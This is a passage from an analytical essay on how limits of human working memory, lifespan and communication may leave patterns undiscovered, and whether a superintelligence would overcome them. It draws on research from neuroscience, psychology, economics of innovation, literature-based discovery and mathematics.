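In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006; also published with Sudarsanam and Frey) pooled 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Main effects were active more often than two-way interactions, and two-way interactions more often than three-way ones. Mathematically, we would expect roughly this pattern when outcomes change smoothly. If a small change in one factor has an effect proportional to 0.1, an interaction between two such changes is typically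 proportional to 0.01, and one among four to 0.0001. This reasoning fails when a system has sharp thresholds or works like a code, as the stairwell light does.

The pooled experiments may make nature look simpler than it is. People probably chose factors that they already suspected mattered, so they would seldom have included one that acts only in combination with three others. Even if only a small share of the interactions among many factors matter, there could still be many that do. An experiment with seven factors has 7 possible main effects and 21 two-way interactions, but 64 interactions among four or more factors.

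Studies of nerve cells allow a more exact test, because researchers can record many variables at once for a long time. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina as they responded to films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each. Most pairs of cells fired almost independently, with nine tenths of the correlations between −0.02 and 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

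Treating the cells as independent, though natural, would have given badly wrong predictions. Ten of them fired in the same window several times a minute, which independent cells would do about once every three weeks. One particular pattern of firing and silence among ten cells appeared once a minute, but would have appeared once in three years if the cells were independent.

That looks like evidence of complicated interactions among many cells, so the researchers tested whether correlations between pairs of cells could explain it. For groups of ten cells, they built a model that matched each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation but was otherwise as random as possible. The model has 55 adjustable numbers, while a full description of ten cells needs 1,023. They then compared entropies. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and it falls as more relations between the cells are included.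 If *S*₁ is the entropy when the cells are treated as independent, *S*₂ the entropy of the model with pairs, and *S* the true entropy, the share explained by pairs is (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/(*S*₁ − *S*). This share was about 90 per cent for the retina, whereas it would be zero for the switches and the stairwell light.

Schneidman and colleagues found similar results in the guinea pig retina, and an even higher share in cortical nerve cells grown in a dish. They could measure the true entropy directly only for groups of up to about 15 cells, so larger groups might behave differently. Even so, the system needed very few high-order interactions, although it had seemed to depend on them.

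The retina also shows that a pattern can have too many parts for a person to follow even when the interactions are only between pairs. Ten cells form 45 pairs, and forty form 780. A person can understand any one of these relations, and most are so weak that leaving one out would make little difference. The large effects come from all of them acting together, which a person can't work out mentally but a computer can calculate from a table of pairs.

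### Cloud laws

Noah Smith's "cloud laws" would be regularities too diffuse for anyone to state, and finding them might require considering many things together. In Noahpinion, he places them between the simple laws of textbook physics and chaos, where the smallest measurement error soon ruins any prediction. He asks whether economics, sociology and political science might follow such laws, and whether plasma, air turbulence and some unusual materials might too. If so, AI could let people control these things even if nobody could explain the principles to a student. Smith thinks this would depend less on how clever the AI was than on its "ability to hold huge amounts of data in its working memory".

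His main example, language, supports only part of this idea. It shows that a regularity can be real and learnable even though people tried for decades and failed to write it down in a form that a programmer could use. But children learn to talk, so human brains handle this regularity very well. Speakers don't need to hold the rules of conversation in working memory, because most of the processing is automatic.

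The same is true of another of Smith's examples, the German company Zeiss, which makes extremely smooth mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. Smith says nobody knows how Zeiss does it, not even its employees, because each of them has picked up a different set of small tricks, often without noticing. He suggests that AI could use cameras and sensors to gather this knowledge and improve on it. That might be very valuable, but the employees can already make the mirrors. Protein structure is a better example of a diffuse pattern that was out of reach, because AI systems can predict it and people cannot work it out by eye.

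Smith conjectures that the idea extends to other subjects. The lack of simple laws in economics, for instance, could mean that economies follow cloud laws, but it could also mean that they are chaotic or that the data are too poor to tell. To show that a cloud law exists, someone would have to use it to predict new cases better than existing models do.

### Three causes and six steps

People also miss things when they try to predict what will happen next. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experts make decisions, found that they often mentally simulate how a situation will develop from one state to the next. These simulations seldom involve more than about three causal factors and six transitions between states. Klein suspected that working memory sets this limit.

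Sotala builds an argument on this finding. One of Klein's examples is a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. He used three factors (the rates of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and was fairly accurate. Less expert people could name only inflation and unemployment, and they mostly relied on their political leanings instead of building a simulation.

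The professor's main mistake was about unemployment. He expected it to start rising after about six months, from less than 1 per cent to perhaps 10, as the government closed unproductive factories. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless than it had promised. Sotala points out that adding this one variable, the government's caution, to the professor's next simulation might make it much more accurate.

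Good forecasters consider more than three factors, but they may not be able to simulate how those factors interact. Sotala quotes a forecaster who was trying to decide whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in 2014. The country had large reserves and could tolerate low prices, but it also needed money for social spending, and it might think a cut wouldn't raise prices. The forecaster concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." This was correct, but it was an intuitive judgment based on a list of factors. A real simulation would use rules for how each factor affects the others, which someone could inspect and correct. Sotala expects that an AI with a larger working memory could run such simulations with far more variables, and could follow several lines of inquiry at once and share results between them.

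He also argues that the gain does not require considering an enormous number of variables. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If considering a few more factors can help this much, a moderately larger working memory might have large effects.

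The same evidence could also be explained by the best forecasters choosing better factors. The professor's forecast went wrong because he took the government at its word, and being able to hold a fourth factor in mind would not have led him to consider the government's caution. Sotala partly allows for this, noting that differences in working memory between people may reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, and that giving a simulated brain more computer memory would not enlarge its working memory. His argument is strongest for subjects in which experts know which factors matter but cannot follow how they all interact. Even there, people can write down the relations and have a computer simulate them, as weather forecasters do.

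### Whether a small window helps

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn which actions will succeed from as few observations as possible. Some psychologists have argued that a small working memory helps people do this. Yaakov Kareev made the case in *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000). He assumed that people judge whether two things are correlated from about seven cases, because they cannot keep more in mind. Small samples often exaggerate a strong correlation, so people who rely on them should notice it sooner.

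Suppose two things agree 80 per cent of the time, and a cautious observer believes they are linked only if they agree in every case sampled. The chance of this is 33 per cent with five cases and 11 per cent with ten, so an observer who samples five cases is three times as likely to discover the link as one who samples ten.

However, small samples also make unrelated things look linked more often. Two unrelated things that agree half the time will agree in all of five cases about 3 per cent of the time, and in all of ten cases about 0.1 per cent of the time. The smaller sample still does better if we subtract the rate of false alarms from the rate of discoveries, but only because the observer requires agreement in every case. If agreement in 80 per cent of cases is enough, the difference is 55 percentage points with five cases and 62 with ten.

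Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, found the same reversal in a simulation comparing samples of five and ten. Samples of five did better when the observer required a sample correlation of at least 0.8 or 0.9, and samples of ten did better when the threshold was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The psychologists Juslin and Olsson raised a related objection in 2005, that Kareev had considered only cases in which a correlation existed and had not asked how likely an observed correlation was to be real. They argued that his conclusions no longer held once the analysis included that probability.

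Kareev replied in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005) that his analysis was justified once one weighed the costs and benefits of every outcome. He argued that any remaining advantage of larger samples came from failing to distinguish weak correlations from strong ones. This defends small samples only for particular purposes. For example, if missing a danger is much worse than fleeing from nothing, it may be worth accepting some false alarms to catch a strong correlation early. *The effect of working memory capacity limitations on the intuitive assessment of correlation* (Cahan and Mor, 2007) raised another difficulty. If people base their judgment on the first few cases they meet, a small capacity makes a correlation look stronger to some people and weaker to others, and weaker on average.

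Experiments have given the theory mixed support. In a 1997 study, Kareev and two colleagues showed people a series of envelopes in two colours and asked them to guess which of two objects each contained. People with smaller memory spans did better. *A Critique of the Small Sample Account of Covariation Detection* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp, 2004) reports two extended versions of the task, only one of which showed this advantage. Partway through, the researchers changed the relation between colour and contents. Under the theory, people with small spans should have noticed sooner, because old cases would drop out of their samples faster. But people with larger spans did better after the change in the first experiment, and there was no difference in the second.

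Gaissmaier and colleagues suggest another reason people with small spans might sometimes do well. In a similar task, children soon settle on the more frequent answer, while adults look for a complicated rule that would make them right every time, and do worse. A larger capacity can lead people to find patterns that aren't there, much as a search through millions of sets does.

This is a real hazard for a machine, but a machine with a large memory could avoid it by demanding stronger evidence or by considering fewer cases when that works better. A person with a small memory can't choose to hold more cases in mind. Kareev's argument also concerns correlations between two variables, for which seven cases can be informative. Four yes-or-no variables have sixteen possible combinations, so someone who can keep only seven cases in mind will miss at least nine of them.

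## What a limited lifetime leaves unlearned and unconnected

People can write down the cases they can't hold in working memory, but writing and reading notes takes time. A limited lifespan restricts how much each person can learn, so facts that belong together are often split among different people.

### How much a person can read

Someone who reads for four hours every day at 250 words a minute gets through 60,000 words a day, or about 1.1 billion in 50 years. That takes 73,000 hours, nearly as many as the 80,000 in a 40-year career of 40-hour weeks, 50 weeks a year. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, puts the outer limit on human learning at well under a million hours of experience. A century has only about 877,000 hours, including sleep.

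Researchers worldwide published 3,525,866 science and engineering articles in 2024, 61 per cent more than in 2014, according to *Discovery* (2026) from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. If an average article has 5,000 words, our reader needs 20 minutes for each and finishes twelve a day.

| Material | Time needed at four hours a day |
|---|---|
| Abstracts of all 2024 articles, at 250 words each | 40 years |
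| All 2024 articles in the health sciences | 177 years |
| All 2024 articles | 805 years |
| All articles from 2014 to 2024 | about 7,000 years |

In 50 years, the reader would finish 219,000 articles, about as many as the world published in 23 days of 2024.

Nobody needs to read every article. Many repeat one another, and NCSES warns that paper mills, which produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship of them, may be inflating the count. Researchers search for what they need and skip the rest. This works well when they know what is relevant to their problem, but it can't help them find something whose relevance nobody has noticed.

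### The burden of knowledge

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a newcomer must learn before reaching the edge of a field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that people can hand over a machine or a patent but not an education. Every inventor is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues.

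His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, and he had to join them.

Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 categories of technology. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample, and estimated that the age at first patent was rising by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he checked how often people who patented alone switched fields for their next patent. That probability fell by about 6 per cent per decade.

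He also compared fields. For each patent he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on, as a measure of how much knowledge lay behind it. Inventions with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents, for instance, averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Surprisingly, the age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field.

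Jones explains this with a model in which each field is a circle of knowledge of depth *D*, and an inventor learns a fraction *b* of the circle, for a total of *b* × *D*. If one field offered a better living for the same amount of study, more people would enter it until the advantage disappeared. As a result, everyone in a generation studies about the same amount, and inventors in deeper fields cover a smaller fraction of the circle. If *D* doubles while education stays the same, *b* halves. Covering the whole circle takes 1/*b* people, rounded up, so inventors who each know a quarter of it need to work in teams of four. Education lengthens over time in the model, so inventors specialize more only if *D* grows faster than education does.

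Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, had already found a delay among 544 Nobel prizewinners and 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology. On average they did their great work at about 39, and this age rose by five or six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population could explain this rise, since a country with more 50-year-olds will have more discoveries by 50-year-olds, so Jones compared the ages of the American innovators with those of Americans in the census. He estimated that innovators began making major contributions at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and that they did not make up for the later start by being more productive after middle age. Their expected lifetime achievement therefore fell by 30 per cent. He found no such trend among athletes, whose sports do not require them to learn more each generation.

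Longer formal education explains part of the delay. Over a century, the age at which Nobel prizewinners earned their highest degree rose by about four years, roughly half the rise in the age at which they began making major contributions. Jones suggests that further training after the doctorate may account for some of the rest.

Scientists' careers also appear to have narrowed. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) examined 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. They found that the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as *N*^*β*, where *N* is the scientist's number of papers and a higher *β* means a broader career. For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, *β* was 0.72, so ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi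 had a *β* of 0.23, which meant only 1.7 times as many fields for the same increase in papers. The share of new scientists who were generalists, meaning those in the top quarter for *β*, fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines studied.

Recent data are less clear about individuals. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled 47,959 articles from six broad fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37 per cent, and the topics within an article became slightly more closely related. Both changes fit the burden of knowledge. But established researchers' own publications did not become narrower. Their breadth rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be due to chance.

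This may not mean that researchers know as wide a range of things as before. A statistician who joins more and larger teams will publish on more varied topics without learning a new subject. To avoid this problem, Jones measured specialisation only among inventors who worked alone.

### Whether discoveries are getting harder

If each researcher has a shorter productive career and a narrower range, a country should need more researchers to make the same progress. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that the United States does. They measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, and divided it by the number of researchers that research spending could employ. Since the 1930s, that number had risen 23-fold and progress per researcher had fallen 41-fold,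 halving about every 13 years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in specific fields. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006, although productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

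These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose a fixed number of researchers raise a crop's yield from two tonnes per hectare to three in one decade, and to four in the next. They add one tonne each time, but growth falls from 50 to 33 per cent, so by this measure they have become less productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

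Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the usual interpretation more directly. They followed the patents of US firms for 45 years and found that the number of patents firms got for a given amount of research rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also tended to have faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth left over after accounting for patents declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can patent trivial ones, but the 2025 version of the paper found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

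If discoveries are getting harder, the reason may be that earlier researchers made the easy ones, rather than that lives are short. In Jones's growth model, running out of easy discoveries has much the same effect on the economy as a rising burden of knowledge, so growth statistics can't be used to tell the two apart. His evidence on ages and specialisation suggests that the burden of knowledge is part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how large a part.

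In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are ever deeper and harder to fool. He grants that productivity is falling partly because large stocks of knowledge are hard to maintain, and that machines are very good at maintaining them. But he attributes the loss of easy discoveries to the problems themselves, so it would slow any researcher, including a machine. His argument is persuasive only if people and machines find the same discoveries easy.

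### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Specialisation can leave a discovery unmade even when every specialist does excellent work. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson gave what is still the best-known example. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which small blood vessels in their fingers or toes close up and leave them white and numb. Swanson's reasoning went as follows:

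1. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped together easily, and blood vessels that narrowed too readily.
2. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump, and that it could make vessels less prone to narrowing.
3. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson could find nobody who had suggested in print that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.
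4. He therefore proposed it, as a hypothesis for doctors to test.

Someone who reads in one literature that A affects B, and in another that B affects C, can ask whether A affects C. Researchers now call this literature-based discovery, and much of it uses software to search for the connecting terms.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks. The researchers measured how long patients could keep their hands in cold water before an attack began. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, that time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 for those taking fish oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. The trial supported Swanson's hypothesis for one group of patients, but it was very small.

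The link between fish oil and Raynaud's has only three parts, well within anyone's working memory. Finding it did not take a lifetime of reading either, since a few dozen papers on each side, at 20 minutes each, come to perhaps 30 hours. The difficulty was knowing which papers to compare, since the articles published in 2024 alone form about six trillion pairs. The link could count as a case of neglect, because a doctor who happened to look in the right place would have found it in a week. But people had no practical way to look everywhere such a link might be.

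Researchers also have reasons to stay in their own fields. Hill, Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far scientists and inventors moved from their previous work. They found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further people moved, the less impact their new work had. A specialist in blood vessels who spends a year reading about nutrition is probably taking a risk with her career.

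Swanson's method produces many false leads because its reasoning is not logically valid. Aspirin lowers fever, and malaria causes fever, but aspirin does not cure malaria, because the fever is only a symptom. In other cases, a substance changes the intermediate factor too little to matter, or does so only at a dose nobody could take, or has the opposite effect on the disease through another mechanism. Broad terms such as inflammation or stress connect almost everything in medicine to almost everything else.

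The number of leads also grows quickly. If the literature links each topic to 100 others, a two-step search from one topic can reach as many as 10,000. If one in a thousand of those is a real and useful connection, the search would return ten useful leads and 9,990 false or useless ones. A reader with good judgment could discard many of the bad leads immediately, but the plausible ones would still need experiments. With unlimited reading time, someone would have had the idea about fish oil sooner, but would still have needed the trial to test it.

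### Whether longer lives would help

Jones doubts that ordinary gains in lifespan would do much to make up for short careers, because they add years at the end of life, when people produce little. This decline may come from reduced effort as much as from reduced ability, but either way, a few more years of retirement do not replace eight lost years of early adulthood. The argument about superintelligence instead requires a mind that keeps working at its best for centuries.

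Longer lives could even slow science down. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more on average. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had been in a position to block rivals through journals or funding committees, so outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader.

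If every scientist worked for twice as long, such openings would come about half as often. However, the study does not show that science gains overall when a leading scientist dies, since the death also ends that person's own work. It also concerns one scientist's effect on others, whereas a single long-lived mind could change direction without waiting for anyone to leave, unless it became attached to its own early ideas.

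Some evidence suggests that scientists become attached to ideas from early in their careers. Lin and colleagues studied disruptive papers, which later researchers tend to cite without also citing the older work behind them. They found that scientists became less likely to write such papers as their careers went on, and that the reference they cited most often over a career tended to come from its early years. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with more beginners tend to produce more disruptive work, regardless of team size.

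Generalists declined too, but from a higher level, and late in their careers they were about as likely to write a disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. They also relied less on references from their early years. Perhaps moving between fields keeps people open to new ideas, or perhaps open-minded people move more. Either way, losing originality with experience does not seem inevitable, and a longer life need not make a mind more rigid.

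It is less clear whether discoveries need one long life or just more hours of work, which many people could supply. If science had 1,000 fields and each person could master two in a lifetime, 499,500 people could cover every pair. That is fewer than the nearly 600,000 full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health whom NCSES counts in the United States alone. For connections like the one Swanson found, more hours would be enough if people divided up the fields sensibly.

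Connections among three fields are much harder to cover. There are about 166 million sets of three, and someone who knows only two fields can't cover any of them without help. A person who lived long enough to master ten fields would cover 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Five people with ordinary lifespans could learn the same ten fields, two each, in the same total time, but they would cover only five pairs and no sets of three. The better the five can explain their fields to one another, the smaller the advantage of the long life.

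A researcher who lives longer can also make better use of her education. In Jones's model in *Age and Great Invention*, researchers choose how long to study to maximize their lifetime output. Each extra year of study makes all the remaining years more productive but leaves one fewer of them. Suppose the first 20 years of life yield nothing a researcher can use directly, and each further year of study adds one unit to her annual output. If she must stop work at 60, she should study until 40, and she will then produce 20 units a year for 20 years, or 400 in all. If she could work until 100 without getting any worse, she should study until 60 and would then produce 40 units a year for 40 years, or 1,600 in all, which is twice what two people who stop at 60 would produce together.

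In the same example, the burden of knowledge adds ten years of preparation. If the first 30 years yield nothing directly useful, the researcher who stops at 60 can produce at most 225 units instead of 400. Working at full strength until 70 would bring her maximum back to 400.

These calculations assume that each additional year of study helps a researcher as much as the one before. If she soon learns everything relevant to her problem, more study adds nothing, and doubling the length of her career only about doubles what she produces. Two people with careers of the original length would then do nearly as well. A long life is therefore most valuable in subjects where each discovery depends on understanding a great deal at once, and less valuable where people can divide the work into separate pieces.

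When progress depends on experiments, longer lives and more researchers can't remove all the waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A mind that had read every medical paper could have proposed fish oil for Raynaud's along with thousands of other treatments, but doctors would still have had to find patients to test each one.

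## How far writing, computers and groups overcome the limits

Researchers take notes, run programs and divide work with colleagues, so many critics of the argument think a superintelligence should be compared with humanity and its tools rather than with one unaided person. If they are right, one person's small working memory and short life matter much less. The physicist David Deutsch, François Chollet, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all take this view, for different reasons.

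### Universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A brain can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
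3. Another mind might have special hardware for grasping some concept. But that hardware could only be another kind of computer, so an artificial device that sent the same signals to a human brain would do the same job.

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his reply. Deutsch writes that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch thinks that claiming people lack something no machine could supply amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

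Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. A limit on an evolved animal's understanding would not be supernatural. This answers the charge that believing in such a limit is superstitious, but it doesn't show which step of Deutsch's argument is wrong.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only what people could understand eventually. Deutsch himself tells Patel that some problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With 26 cities there are about 8 trillion trillion round trips, and a computer checking a million a second would need almost 250 billion years.

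People don't usually solve problems by trying every option, as Deutsch points out in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). A chess player tries to understand the position instead. Similarly, mathematicians have found methods that rule out most routes in the travelling salesman problem without listing them, and computers now solve problems with thousands of cities. Understanding can therefore replace a great deal of speed, but finding the method also takes time.

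Patel doubts that people can expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch supposes. He also points out that more than one in five Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and asks whether they could all explain quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, brain damage aside, only culture and interest hold them back. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. If that is right, they could learn any subject, but each new one may take years, and nobody has enough years for all of them. Deutsch's view is thus compatible with premise 4, that a mind without human limits would find many patterns with little time and effort.

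### An upper bound on intelligence

Chollet bases his objection on a definition of intelligence as a ratio of skill to experience. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he says this ratio has a maximum, just as an engine can't get more energy out of its fuel than the fuel contains. Near the maximum, he says, improvement is like "making the ball rounder". He says people wrongly imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, which could increase without end.

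Chollet counts speed, working memory and recall as separate from intelligence, so he is claiming both that clever people already learn almost as efficiently as possible and that their tools make up for most of what their brains lack.

The writer Alex Towell disputes both claims in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Against the claim about efficiency, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. He argues that human learning may be close to ideal for the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions, but poor for problems with hundreds of interacting parts.

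The theorem is too weak to establish this. It averages over every conceivable problem, including those in which the past has no bearing on the future and no learner could do well, so we can't infer from it how well people learn from real-world data. Chollet's side also has little direct evidence. Towell cites a human score of about 85 per cent on ARC, Chollet's test, in which people work out the rule behind a small puzzle from a few examples. That score isn't evidence that people do nearly as well as possible on large puzzles.

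### Where the person ends and the tool begins

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology", Narayanan and Kapoor suggest comparing power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. People's brains have barely changed since before they had much technology, but knowledge and tools now let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, modern people are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, and AI is one more tool.

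They accept that people have limits, above all in speed, but think these seldom matter because few tasks require very fast reactions or long sequential calculations. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic system and keep overall control.

This history is good evidence that the brain does not set a fixed limit on what humanity can do, but weaker evidence that the brain does not slow humanity down. People who could hold twenty things in mind might have reached the same point thousands of years sooner.

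How far tools overcome human limits also depends on whether AI counts as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. But they also note that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves. Such a team plays superhuman chess, but the person contributes almost nothing. If AI counts as a tool, premise 3 may well be false, because people with tools can find whatever the AI can find. The AI would still be making discoveries that people could not make without it, and the dispute would shift to whether people can keep control of it. To find out what people miss because of their limits, we have to compare the AI with people who have every tool except such an AI.

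### Storing and relating

In response to Chollet's second claim, Towell argues that a notebook stores things but does not relate them to one another. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to think about their relations a few at a time. Towell uses Miller's figure of seven, though Cowan's four would strengthen his point. He concludes that the reader cannot see a pattern that shows only in all 500 together, however good the notebook is.

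A person with a notebook can calculate with more numbers than working memory can hold. A shopkeeper can't hold 500 prices in mind, but can add them up on paper and see that the total is wrong. Each step involves two numbers, but the result depends on all 500. Writing can therefore reveal a pattern with any number of parts, if someone knows which calculation to do. People often get the idea for a calculation by seeing how several things fit together, and for that they still depend on working memory.

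People can also calculate a result without understanding it. One commenter in the discussion of Deutsch imagines teaching himself, as a small child, the rules of Boolean logic, which computers use to combine true and false. The child could carry out every operation correctly, but he would have no idea why he was doing it and couldn't work out a rule again if he forgot it. The commenter adds that Einstein's pencil was useful because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason further with them. A person can use a result that is too large to hold in mind, but can't easily build on it.

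For effective superintelligence, it matters only partly whether anyone understands an answer. An engineer can use a correct answer that nobody understands, but a scientist will find it harder to work out where else the same idea might apply.

### Three limits that compound

Other people help more than paper does, because each of them brings another working memory and another lifetime. But they have to explain things to one another, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths lists this limited communication as one of three basic human limits, along with limited time, which restricts how much data a person can learn from, and limited computation, because each person has one brain.

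According to Griffiths, the limits make one another worse. People's short time and single brain would matter less if they could compute more in the time they have and easily use other brains. He points out that if communication were perfect, an intelligent system could be eaten by a tiger without disaster, because another copy could carry on with everything it had learned. People have to rely on teaching, language, writing and the division of labour instead. He regards companies and scientific journals as ways of getting past the limits of one life and one brain.

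People also cope with limited computation by breaking a problem into smaller ones. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any starting position in 20 moves or fewer. These shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, using between a few dozen and a few hundred memorised sequences, and a short booklet can explain the whole method. This makes the problem manageable, but the solver misses every route that does not pass through the chosen goals.

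Knowledge is hardest to explain when people don't know how they know it. Towell suggests that people have a hunch when the automatic part of the mind has detected a pattern too complicated to put into words. A mechanic, for example, may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. Whether or not Towell is right, the mechanic can't write this knowledge down, so a colleague may need years of practice to acquire it.

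Groups can still accumulate such knowledge, as Zeiss has with its mirrors. Another example in Noahpinion is refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from each other. Chinese refiners have learned over four decades to do it cheaply, and their American and Japanese competitors can't quickly copy them.

### A proof in 15,000 pages

Mathematics lets people working together communicate much better, because a mathematician can state exactly what she has proved and others can rely on it. The classification of finite simple groups may be the most impressive result people have produced this way.

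In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that there are 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, since any of its six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be reversed. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of these simple groups, made up of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

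About 100 mathematicians proved that nothing is missing from the list, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages every working day would need about six years to finish them, and reading is much quicker than discovering. If each author had spent ten years on the project, it would have taken 1,000 years of work. Groups can therefore complete work that no individual could finish in a lifetime.

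Mathematicians got past the limit of working memory by using earlier theorems without keeping the proofs in mind. The statement of a theorem may be a few lines long even when the proof takes hundreds of pages, and it works like a chunk that people can pass to one another. This makes a proof of any length possible, but a mistake in one article can affect all the articles that rely on it, and the people who wrote those articles may never see the mistake.

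机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, although part of the proof was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the main gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages.

Checking the whole proof was almost as hard as writing it. The journalist 韩 (2026) explains in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that its articles come from different periods and use different symbols, definitions and unstated assumptions. To be certain of a proof, mathematicians can translate it into a language that a computer checks step by step. Doing this for the Feit–Thompson theorem, one of the results the classification depends on, took 15 people six years.

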